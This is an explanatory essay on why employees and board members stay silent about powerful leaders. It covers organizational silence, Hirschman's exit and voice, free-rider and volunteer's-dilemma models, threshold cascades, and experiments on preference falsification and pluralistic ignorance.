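# Why employees and board members stay silent about powerful leaders

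## What does it mean for criticism of a leader to be suppressed?

People who work under a powerful leader, or sit on the board that oversees one, often have doubts about the leader that they never raise with anyone able to act on them. Researchers in management, economics and political science have studied this behaviour for decades, under names such as employee silence and organizational silence. Some leaders silence their critics by order, threat or contract. It is harder to explain why a leader hears almost nothing but agreement when many people in the organisation privately doubt the leader and nobody has ordered them to keep quiet.

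*Sounds of Silence*, by the management scholars Morrison and Milliken, describes this situation with a version of the emperor's new clothes. Everyone can see that the chief executive is naked, but staff talk about it only behind closed doors. In public, most say nothing and a few compliment the outfit. The chief executive believes the compliments, which are examples of preference falsification, meaning the public expression of a view one does not hold because of social or material pressure. Of the working business students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85 percent had at some point felt unable to speak up about a concern at work. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Neither figure is specific to criticism of leaders, and business students are not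 a cross-section of workers, but the experience seems to be common.

### Voice, silence and retaliation

Voice means openly telling someone who could act on it that something is wrong. For example, some drivers at a delivery company might think the head of operations has set a schedule that leaves too little time for rest. A driver who tells the head of operations this has used voice, but one who only grumbles to other drivers has not, because they cannot change the schedule.

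Silence here means withholding a concern, so a driver who says nothing because the schedule seems fine is not being silent. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect their staff, makes the same distinction. Researchers who study voice usually count employees' suggestions, but a low count may only mean that the employees had none to make.

How much employees speak up is only weakly related to how much they hold back. Sherf and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between the two, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, take this weak link to suggest that employees speak up about some things while keeping quiet about others. Employees who give a chief executive plenty of suggestions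 about the product may therefore still be withholding criticism of the chief executive.

Retaliation is harm done to a person because they criticised or reported. The driver who complained might lose the job, or might simply get the worst routes from then on. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's law on protecting people who report breaches, lists suspension, dismissal, demotion, withheld promotion and transfer of duties among the forms of retaliation it forbids, and it also bans threats and attempts. Its definition of retaliation, which the law firm KG Legal quotes in *Whistleblowers what are retaliatory actions*, covers omissions as well as acts. Much of the harm a manager can do is through omissions, such as not renewing a contract. The directive concerns reports about breaches of European Union law. A driver who says only that the head of operations is bad at the job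 has reported no breach, but harming that driver for saying so is still retaliation in the sense used here.

Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing by one's organisation to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A driver who tells the transport regulator that the company falsifies its rest records is a whistleblower. Much criticism of leaders isn't whistleblowing, since a leader can be evasive or out of their depth without breaking the law. But the line is blurred, because most researchers use Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's 1985 definition, which includes immoral and illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones.

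A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished stay silent because they have seen others punished or expect to be punished themselves. If a driver complains and is then given the worst routes, the other drivers notice and keep their own complaints to themselves. A chilling effect can also occur when nobody has retaliated. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the two events are connected. The story spreads by word of mouth, and soon people across the organisation believe that it punishes those who express negative views.

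### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the classic account of what people do when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people reluctant to leave even when nothing material ties them to it. Because loyal members put off leaving, they have more occasion to complain, so in Hirschman's theory loyalty tends to help criticism. Leaders who demand loyalty usually mean something close to the opposite, that people should keep their criticism to themselves.

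The book assumed that exit generally involves no loss, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman (1980), in an essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, revised both assumptions. Leaving does involve a loss when the two sides have invested in each other, as when a manufacturer has spent years training a specialised supplier. (An employee whose skills and standing are worth most inside one company is in a similar position.) And speaking up sometimes stops feeling like a burden. Hirschman's example was the wave of American protest in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, when people sought out the chance to take part.

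Hirschman expected this reversal mainly where the public interest is at stake. Customers buy something else if a food product starts to taste worse, but they complain if it turns out to be a health hazard. Similarly, the traditional advice on Wall Street was to sell your shares if you disliked the management, but American universities that held shares began to press companies to change when the issue was pollution or racial discrimination. Hirschman wrote that the reversal comes to some people some of the time, so speaking up is still ordinarily a sacrifice. But a theory that treats it as always a sacrifice will fail to account for some of the people who speak.

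Leaders also learn much less from exit than from voice. When someone resigns without giving reasons, the leader learns that they left but not why. Hirschman noted that even this signal can disappear when a firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. A company that recruits easily may be just as slow to notice unhappy staff.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that leaving and speaking are two separate decisions, since people can complain or keep quiet whether they leave or stay. He also called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term loose enough to account for almost any outcome. The objection has force here because attachment to an organisation might lead one employee to confront its leader and another to protect that leader from embarrassment, so knowing that employees are loyal does not tell us which of them will speak.

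### Organizational silence and its kinds

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) ask why staying and saying nothing becomes the usual response across a whole organisation, rather than why one employee speaks and another does not. They use "organizational silence" to mean employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems.

Morrison and Milliken's account starts with senior managers, who, like most people, find criticism threatening, and find it more so and less believable when it comes from subordinates. Many also hold unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organization. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, show annoyance at bad news, seldom ask for feedback, and tend to ask people who already agree with them. Employees talk to each other,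 often relying on second-hand information, and come to share the view that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Management may then mistake their silence for agreement, which reinforces the beliefs that led to it. Morrison and Milliken expect this pattern to be more likely where the top team has been together a long time, where there are many layers of hierarchy, and where senior managers come from outside the organization.

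Later research supports some parts of this theory better than others. *Mapping the Recent Evidence on Employee Silence* (Peng, 2026) reviewed 93 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Abusive leadership, bullying and perceived injustice were fairly consistently associated with greater silence, while personality traits gave mixed results. But about 91 percent of the studies were quantitative, mostly surveys in which employees described their own behaviour, often at a single point in time. Such surveys can show that silence and bad leadership occur together, but they are much weaker evidence about which came first, or about whether employees who report silence would have had anything important to say.

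Silence is something people do, and fear, resignation and loyalty are possible reasons for doing it. A frightened person may speak anyway, and a silent one may not be frightened in the least. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, sorted silence by motive into three types, and Lainidi and colleagues describe a fourth that later researchers added. A questionnaire that *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* used with Swedish care managers puts several of these motives into plain words:

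- Defensive silence, also called quiescent, comes from fear. Respondents chose statements such as "fear of negative consequences" or referred to bad experiences when they had spoken up before.
- Acquiescent silence comes from resignation: "nothing would have changed anyway".
- Prosocial silence protects other people or the organisation. The questionnaire's example is not wanting to embarrass others, and it is the nearest of the four to loyalty in the everyday sense.
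- Opportunistic silence serves the person who keeps it, for instance by preserving an advantage that comes from knowing something others do not.

Fear and resignation are easy to confuse because the same event can produce both. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses* brings together studies in which some nurses described concerns that went unaddressed while colleagues treated those who had raised them as troublemakers. A nurse watching this could learn both that speaking up is risky and that it achieves nothing. The two lessons seem to affect people differently. Sherf and colleagues found that psychological safety, roughly the belief that one can speak without being harmed for it, was more strongly related to silence, while the belief that one's words would have an effect was more strongly related to voice. Reassuring people that they are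 safe might therefore reduce what they hold back without giving them much reason to speak.

Some researchers use "silence" more broadly. The questionnaire in *Trauma exposure and depression among frontline health professionals during COVID-19 outbreak* includes "disregardful" silence, measured partly with the statement "I am not concerned about the hospital affairs". Someone who sincerely agrees has no concern to withhold, so is not silent in the sense used here.

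These motives look alike from the outside. Van Dyne and colleagues predicted that observers would misjudge the reasons for silence more often than the reasons for speech, because silence gives them few clues. A chief executive can mistake fear for agreement, and a critic of that executive can make the opposite mistake.

### What a chief executive controls and what a board is for

A chief executive influences most of what an employee stands to lose. Directly or through managers, the chief executive decides who gets hired, promoted and dismissed, what people earn, and which projects receive money. The chief executive also controls what staff learn about the company's plans and what the board learns about the staff. Influence over an employee's reputation may last longest, because a future employer is likely to ask a former one for an opinion. Simply knowing that the chief executive has these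 powers can discourage employees from criticizing, even if the chief executive has no thought of retaliating.

The board of directors is supposed to check the chief executive's power. Shareholders elect the board in an ordinary company, while in many nonprofit organisations the sitting directors choose new ones. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, approves the largest decisions and monitors the organisation's performance. If it loses confidence in the chief executive, it can dismiss them, usually by majority vote. Most large companies also have independent directors, who are not executives of the company, so that not everyone judging the chief executive also reports to them.

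The formal power to dismiss a leader is not always enough to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Directors also depend heavily on management for information. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that at companies building the most advanced AI systems, the board and even senior management may be unable to tell whether the company is following its own safety rules, because the people who carry out the rules are the ones who know. They suggest using outside reviewers, partly because employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told their superiors, but warn that employees may also censor themselves in front of the reviewer.

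Board members can stay silent too, and they can be targeted. The current consolidated text of the directive on reporting breaches (European Union, 2024) also protects members of a company's management and supervisory bodies, including non-executive members.

### Six explanations

Why, then, might a leader whom many people doubt face so little open criticism? There are six main candidates.

1. Fear of retaliation. People expect that speaking will cost them a job, a promotion or a good reference, and they judge that the cost is too high. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, point out that silence which damages the organisation may still make sense to an employee in this position.
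2. Free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay to produce. Everyone who doubts the leader would gain if somebody spoke, and each would prefer that somebody else did it. Hirschman thought that much apparent apathy about public questions was really strong interest combined with this hope.
3. Ignorance of others' views. Each doubter believes that most colleagues support the leader, and so expects to stand alone.
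4. A sense of futility. People think they could speak safely but that the leader would not listen and nobody else would act.
5. Self-interest or weak conviction. Some people do well under the leader and would rather not disturb the arrangement. Others have doubts that are too slight or too uncertain to be worth a confrontation.
6. Little criticism to suppress. Most people may approve of the leader, or have no particular opinion, and a few unhappy insiders or outside observers may have overestimated the discontent.

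More than one of these explanations can be true of the same organisation, and of the same person, but they suggest different ways to break the silence. Secure protection against dismissal ought to help if people are afraid, but would do little for those who think nobody is listening. A trustworthy anonymous poll could show isolated critics that many others agree with them, or that hardly anyone does. If the problem is free riding, the poll might change very little, since people who know that half the company shares their view can still wait for someone else to speak first.

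## Why does each person wait for someone else to speak?

Suppose a company's delivery drivers all know that they share a complaint about the head of operations, and that the company would change the schedule if any one of them complained. Every driver would then be better rested, but only the one who complained would risk retaliation, so each has a reason to free ride by waiting for someone else to complain.

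Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. Holding a bad leader to account fits this definition, because a company cannot provide better management only to the employees who asked for it. Olson noted that a public good for one group can harm another, and colleagues who owe their positions to the leader may be harmed in this way. The critics may also be wrong about the leader. The argument requires only that several people would gain from a change and know it.

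### Private incentives and a tiny share of the benefit

Olson, an American economist, argued that the rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a common interest, even if they all agree about what they want and how to get it. One member's effort makes no noticeable difference, and each member enjoys the result whether or not they helped. Many social scientists before him had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that the philosopher David Hume had made a point similar to Olson's in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people hardly can, because each will try to leave the work to the others.

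Olson's main comparison was with firms in a competitive market. They would all gain from a higher price, but a firm that cut its output to raise the price would lose sales and leave the price almost unchanged. Olson also noted that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is a powerful motive and nearly everyone benefits from law and order.

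Olson argued that in a large group nobody would notice one member's withdrawal or change their plans because of it, so a rational member would not keep contributing just to avoid setting a bad example. This reasoning is weaker for small groups, and Olson did not fully apply his argument to them. One member of a small group may gain so much from the common goal that it is worth carrying the whole burden alone, and the others then benefit without contributing. A founder with a large shareholding might therefore find it worthwhile to confront a chief executive when an ordinary employee would not.

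Olson's answer for large groups was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed. A trade union, for example, might offer its members cheap insurance. This remedy is awkward for people who want to criticise a leader, because the leader controls most of the rewards and penalties. Promotions for loyal staff and bad references for critics are selective incentives too, and they favour silence. Critics could organise their own rewards, but somebody would have to set up the group that hands them out. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) traces this objection to the social theorist Jon Elster, who points out that the first organisers face the original problem because nobody rewards them for solving it.

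In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock applied Olson's reasoning to the overthrow of governments, arguing that private rewards and punishments, rather than the public benefit, determine who takes part. In a simplified version of the argument presented by Courtois and colleagues, a revolt might succeed without a given person, fail even with them, or be so evenly balanced that their participation decides it. Joining changes the outcome only in the third case. Let V be what the person would gain from a change of government, p the chance that their participation decides the outcome, and C what they expect to lose by joining. Joining is then worthwhile only if p × V is greater than C.

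Suppose that replacing a company's chief executive would be worth $10,000 to an employee, and that the employee's complaint has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the replacement. Complaining also carries a 10 percent risk of losing a job worth $50,000 more to the employee than the next best option. Speaking up then has an expected benefit of $100 and an expected cost of $5,000. If the chief executive were ten times as harmful, the expected benefit would still be only $1,000.

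The harm a leader does may be a poor predictor of whether anyone will object. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, considers the lack of a consistent link between a population's deprivation and its likelihood of rising up one of Tullock's most robust conclusions. Tullock expected the real threats to a dictator to come from the inner circle, whose members have more influence over the outcome and can hope for positions in the next government. Similarly, a deputy who hopes to succeed the chief executive has a private reason to speak that most employees lack, but that hope also makes the deputy's criticism easy to dismiss as ambition.

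Large numbers of people have taken part in revolutions, contrary to what this theory predicts. Courtois and colleagues accept that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but think it absurd as a description of history. One weakness is that the simple version treats p, the chance that one person's action matters, as given, when it depends on what everybody else decides to do.

### The volunteer's dilemma

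In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) described a game in which only one person has to make a sacrifice for everyone to benefit, but each would prefer that someone else did it. *Let George Do It*, a later paper on the same game, gives the example of a hazard that any one of several people could report. One call is enough however large the group, but if they all believe that someone else will call, nobody does.

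In the game, each of N people receives a benefit b if at least one of them speaks. Anyone who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. A person who speaks always gets b − c, while a person who stays silent gets b if somebody else speaks and nothing if nobody does.

Each person's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. Someone would keep quiet if they were sure a colleague would speak, but would speak if they were sure nobody else would, since b − c is better than nothing. (In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is the best choice whatever the others do.) The group could settle into any of N stable arrangements, each with a different person speaking and the rest staying silent. But if nobody is the obvious person to speak, they cannot know which arrangement they are in.

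Game theorists then look for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Each person stays silent with the same probability q, and nobody could do better by acting differently. The chance that all N − 1 other people stay silent is q^(N−1), so silence is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. People will mix between speaking and silence only if the two are equally good, which means that

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

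This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, and so each person stays silent with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody speaks if all N people stay silent, which happens with probability q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If speaking costs half as much as the benefit is worth to each person, so that c/b = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Number of people | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
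|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

The derivation shows why a hundred potential critics are less reliable than two. The chance that everyone else stays silent, q^(N−1), is also the chance that one person's decision to speak will matter, which is Tullock's p. In equilibrium it must equal c/b, whatever the size of the group. If it were lower, each person would do better by waiting, and they would all speak less often until it rose again. Adding people therefore makes each person more reluctant to speak, which slightly more than cancels the advantage of numbers.

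As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks rises toward c/b, the loss from speaking divided by the benefit. If the loss were a tenth of the benefit, this chance would be 1 percent for two people and would never exceed 10 percent, however large the group. A leader who increases the loss from speaking raises this limit. People gain nothing on average by hoping that others will speak, because their expected payoff is b − c, the same as if they had spoken for certain.

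If a person would lose more by speaking (c) than they would gain from the leader's removal (b), speaking always leaves them worse off than if nobody had spoken, so nobody speaks. This is true even when the total benefit to the group is far greater than the speaker's loss. Suppose that each of a thousand employees would gain $10,000 from a leader's removal, and that speaking would cost the critic $15,000. Speaking would produce $10 million of benefits, but no purely self-interested employee would do it, because the critic would end up $5,000 worse off.

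### What people do in larger groups

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play this game in a laboratory in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

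Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. Small departures from the equilibrium make a large difference in a large group. In equilibrium, each person in a group of 100 speaks 0.7 percent of the time if c/b is 0.5. If each spoke 3 percent of the time instead, the chance of complete silence would drop from about 50 percent to about 5 percent. The participants also differed considerably in how willing they were to volunteer.

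Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reached a similar result from a different assumption, that people dislike not knowing the odds. In this model, the chance that somebody volunteers may fall at first as the group grows, but in larger groups somebody is certain to volunteer, because some members always do and others never do.

These results count against the idea that large organisations are bound to be silent, but it is less clear how well they apply to powerful leaders. An employee who accuses the chief executive on impulse may lose a career, which is far worse than the small sum a laboratory participant loses by volunteering on impulse. People presumably act less randomly when a mistake could do them so much harm. If so, a large workforce would protect less against silence than the experiments suggest.

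### Open secrets at work

In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same behaviour among employees. The name refers to the bystander effect in emergencies, in which each person is less likely to help when others are present. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described it in 1968 as a diffusion of responsibility, and Diekmann also had it in mind. Hussain and colleagues argued that employees feel less need to raise a problem when they know their colleagues have the same information. They expected the effect to be strongest when those colleagues got on well with the manager and could easily pass the information on.

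Maryland Smith (2019), the business school of the University of Maryland, summarised the researchers' three studies. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, and found that employees were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as open secrets. The survey cannot rule out other explanations, because the well-known problems may also have been older, or someone may have already raised them. The other two studies were experiments, which are better at isolating a cause. One had 163 undergraduates work in a hierarchy in a laboratory, and the other gave a workplace scenario to 440 working adults in the United States. Both supported the theory.

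In all three studies, the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the obvious rival explanations, fear of speaking up and the belief that it would make no difference. This suggests that people sometimes leave a problem to their colleagues even when they feel safe and expect the manager to listen.

The studies leave some doubt. An employee who regards something as an open secret may stay silent because they assume the manager already knows, rather than because they hope a colleague will take the risk. Most workplace problems are also safer to raise than doubts about the person in charge. Finally, the finding concerns each employee's willingness to speak, and the laboratory games showed that a group may still be more likely to produce at least one speaker even when each member is less willing.

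### Duty, reputation and assigned responsibility

Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma assumes that one voice is enough, so once somebody speaks, nobody else needs to. But a leader can often dismiss a single complaint as a personal grudge, and where several people must speak, each may want others to join them rather than speak in their place. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* combined an experiment with a study that questioned employees repeatedly during their work, and found that people who saw a coworker speak up tended to feel inspired and to speak up more themselves. Both patterns could occur in the same office if people wait for somebody to begin and then join in.

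The model also assumes that people care only about the outcome and what they personally lose by speaking. But some people want to speak up whatever the result. If speaking brings a person satisfaction worth m, or spares them that much guilt, their net loss from speaking is c − m. When m is greater than c, they will speak regardless of what anyone else does. Tullock included one such motive, the entertainment value of taking part, but doubted that people would run severe risks for fun. According to Courtois and colleagues, the economist Morris Silver broadened this in 1974 into a "psychic income" that includes a sense of duty. People get these rewards whether or not the leader falls, so a small chance of making a difference does not reduce them. A company of a thousand is also more likely than a team of five to employ at least one person who feels strongly enough to speak without waiting for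 others.

Appealing to duty risks explaining too much, because one can always say afterwards that those who spoke must have had a strong sense of it. Brian Barry made the same complaint about loyalty. The explanation is informative only if there is evidence, apart from the decision to speak, of who has that sense of duty.

Concern for other people increases the benefit that the speaker counts. The earlier example suggests that this can matter a great deal, although Tännsjö (2007), a philosopher, points out that Tullock thought it made no difference whether people were egoists. An employee who had a 1 in 100 chance of securing $10,000 for each of a thousand colleagues, and who cared about them all equally, would value the attempt at $100,000, well above its expected cost of $5,000. Even an employee who cared a tenth as much about colleagues' interests as about their own would speak. Tullock's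 conclusion holds only if the chance of making a difference is much smaller, or if people care very little about their colleagues.

People may also contribute because they want others to think well of them, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments confirm Hume's observation that this incentive weakens as groups grow. The entry also describes an opposing motive, the wish not to be a "sucker" whose efforts others exploit. An employee who expects colleagues to sympathize in private but keep quiet in the meeting may stay silent out of resentment, even if they could bear the consequences of speaking.

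Assigning the responsibility to a named person reduces the uncertainty about who will speak. Suppose a company makes it one director's job to report staff concerns about the chief executive to the board. If everyone else leaves it to that director, the director knows that nothing will reach the board otherwise. In the model, the chance that the director's decision matters rises from c/b to 1, so the director will speak whenever the benefit of speaking, b, exceeds the personal harm, c, and the 46 percent chance that ten people all stay silent disappears.

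This works only if c is smaller than b for the person named. Otherwise, the company has to change the director's incentives, for instance by protecting them from dismissal or penalising a failure to report. Naming one person also gives everybody else a better excuse to stay silent. A leader who wants to avoid criticism then has only one person to win over or intimidate, and may have helped choose that person.

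## How can most people object and none of them know it?

If several critics must speak before anything changes, each wants colleagues to join in and has to guess whether they will, so the volunteer's dilemma no longer describes their problem.

### A punishment that critics share

Suppose that 100 employees all think their chief executive should leave. Saying so openly is worth 3 units to each of them, perhaps because they are tired of pretending. The chief executive can do 30 units of harm to critics in total, split equally among those who speak. The total is limited because a chief executive can easily sideline one manager but would struggle to run the company after sidelining half of it. If n people speak, each ends up with 3 − 30/n, while anyone who stays silent gets 0.

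| Number who speak | Harm to each | Result for each speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −27 |
| 5 | 6 | −3 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 | +2.7 |

Nobody wants to speak alone, so silence continues if everybody expects it. But if all 100 expect each other to speak, each gains 2.7 by speaking, and nobody would do better by staying silent. The same opinions can support either general silence or general revolt, depending on what people expect of each other. The economist Thomas Schelling developed such models in the 1970s. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same preferences may lead to more than one equilibrium.

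When everyone stays silent, the chief executive doesn't have to punish anyone. Revolt is possible only because the total harm the chief executive can do is limited. If the chief executive could do 30 units of harm to every critic, however many there were, speaking would never be worthwhile.

### Thresholds and cascades

The employees in this example all need the same number of colleagues to speak up before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) considered what happens when this number varies from person to person. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person expects acting to do them more good than harm. Someone with a high threshold may still object strongly. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, whose jobs are less secure, to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers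 with tenure.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot.

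The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. In a company with the second set of thresholds, management would hear one complaint, even though the other 99 employees would join a protest if it were big enough.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have acted by time t. Then

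r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, 2 percent of people have a threshold of 1 percent or lower, so one rioter leads to two. In the altered crowd only 1 percent do, and the process stops at once.

The average threshold can be a poor guide to how many people will act. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation (a measure of spread) rose to about 12.2, the number who acted rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 just past that point. A company could pass such a point by hiring a few people who are bolder and a few who are more timid.

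Luck matters too. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population whose thresholds are evenly spread, then in about half of the groups either nobody acts or only one person does, usually because the group has nobody with a threshold of 0. Two offices of the same company could therefore behave quite differently by chance alone.

### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

Rioters can see roughly how many other people are rioting, but employees deciding whether to criticise a leader have worse information because their colleagues may be hiding what they think.

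Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the economist Timur Kuran's distinction between a person's private preference, which they would express without social pressure, and their public preference, which they actually convey. Preference falsification occurs when the two differ, and it is more misleading than silence. An employee who says nothing in a meeting leaves colleagues to guess, but one who praises the chief executive despite private objections gives them false evidence.

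People will do this even when little is at stake. In experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length after several people working for Asch had all given the same obviously wrong answer. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports that 32 percent of the participants' answers in these trials were wrong and 74 percent of participants gave at least one wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

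*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses preference falsification to explain why some major revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakeable can then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Kuran's *Now out of Never* applies the idea to the fall of the East European governments in 1989 and argues that people had misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so takes a personal toll. This may help explain why they stop so quickly once it seems safe.

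When many people misrepresent their views in the same direction, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it. The psychologists David Krech and Richard Crutchfield described it in 1948 as "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes". *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) collects examples. Students in a 1993 study were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were, and white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation. Researchers have also found it on company boards.

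The mistake can survive because people who know their own praise is insincere tend not to suspect the same of everyone else. Willer and colleagues cite research showing that we usually take other people's public behaviour as a sign of what they privately believe, even when our own behaviour is an act.

### Why private knowledge is not enough

Correcting the mistake may not end the silence. In the shared-punishment example, all 100 employees could know that everyone wants the chief executive to leave and still say nothing, because each also needs to expect the others to speak. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues, most fully in the book *Rational Ritual* (2001), that people can act together when their willingness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone knows, and so on.

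Chwe illustrates the point with four people, each of whom will act only if at least three of the four do. They could be employees sitting around a square table in the order Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, each of whom has confided only in the two people beside them. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing, which makes three, but she knows nothing about Carla, who sits opposite and might support the leader. If Carla did, Ben, who has talked only to Ann and Carla, would know of only one other willing person and would stay silent. Ann can't count on Ben, or on Dev for the same reason, so she says nothing. The others reason the same way, so nobody speaks, although all four are willing and each knows that at least three are. If Ann, Ben and Carla had talked together in one room, they could have acted.

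How people learn about discontent may matter as much as what they learn. Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of staff have lost confidence in the chief executive. If employees each get the result in a private email, they know the figure but not who else has seen it. If they hear it at a company-wide meeting, they also know that everyone else there has heard it.

Even common knowledge that a revolt would succeed might not be enough to start one. It makes a revolt possible, but people may still expect each other to do nothing.

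### Punishing dissent that one privately shares

Pluralistic ignorance is fragile if nobody enforces the official view. In Andersen's story, a child laughs at the naked emperor and the pretence collapses. Centola and colleagues suggest that such pretences often survive because people who offer false praise worry about looking insincere, and attack dissenters to prove they mean it. An employee who privately doubts the chief executive might call a critic disloyal for this reason.

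To find out whether such behaviour could spread, they simulated 1,000 people, of whom five sincerely believed in a norm and 995 privately opposed it. Everyone began by acting on their real beliefs. Each person then repeatedly looked at what others were doing and decided whether to comply and whether to pressure others. An opponent complied if the share of people pressing for the norm, minus the share pressing against it, exceeded the strength of the opponent's conviction. Opponents' convictions ranged from 0 to 0.38. An opponent began pressing others to comply only if the difference exceeded their conviction by more than 0.125.

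When everyone could see everyone else, five believers were too few to sway anybody. But when each person saw only eight neighbours, and the believers were next to each other, the norm spread through almost the whole population. An opponent beside three believers saw three of eight neighbours, or 0.375, pressing for the norm. That was enough to make enforcers of the opponents whose conviction was below 0.25, about two-thirds of them. These new enforcers pressured their own neighbours, and eventually the believers could stop enforcing the norm because opponents were enforcing it.

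Five believers scattered at random usually failed to spread the norm. It also failed to spread when the researchers replaced more than about a tenth of the local ties with ties to random people elsewhere, which gave opponents a better idea of what the population thought. Contact between departments might similarly make false enthusiasm harder to keep up.

A simulation can only work out the consequences of its assumptions, though, and the neighbours in this one never confide in each other. Centola and colleagues mention evidence that points the other way. The sociologist James Kitts studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives and found that close local contact gave members a more accurate view of the group's norms, because they admitted to friends that they broke the dietary rules.

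Willer and colleagues then tested whether real people behave as the simulation assumes. In their first experiment, 52 undergraduates tasted three non-alcoholic wines, supposedly alongside five other tasters, whom a computer simulated. All three samples came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to the third. Four simulated tasters praised the first sample and rated the second even lower than the vinegary one. The participant then rated the wines in view of the group, and the fifth simulated taster dissented by rating the first two samples equally. Just over half of the participants rated the second sample below the identical first one.

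Next, the participants graded the other tasters' ability, half of them publicly and half privately. Those who had gone along with the group gave the dissenter lower grades than the other tasters when the group could see the grades, but preferred the dissenter in private.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave 76 undergraduates a deliberately meaningless essay by the physicist Alan Sokal and told them a Harvard professor had written it. On a scale where an A is 4, participants gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing four others praise it. As in the first experiment, those who praised it turned against the lone dissenter in public, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as everyone else.

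In a third experiment, 45 undergraduates read about someone who had praised the same essay, and guessed what that person privately thought of it. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the essay a low mark for competence, and 6.31 if not. Attacking a critic apparently makes praise more convincing. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, if so, people will go on enforcing a norm as long as the group has insecure members who need to look sincere.

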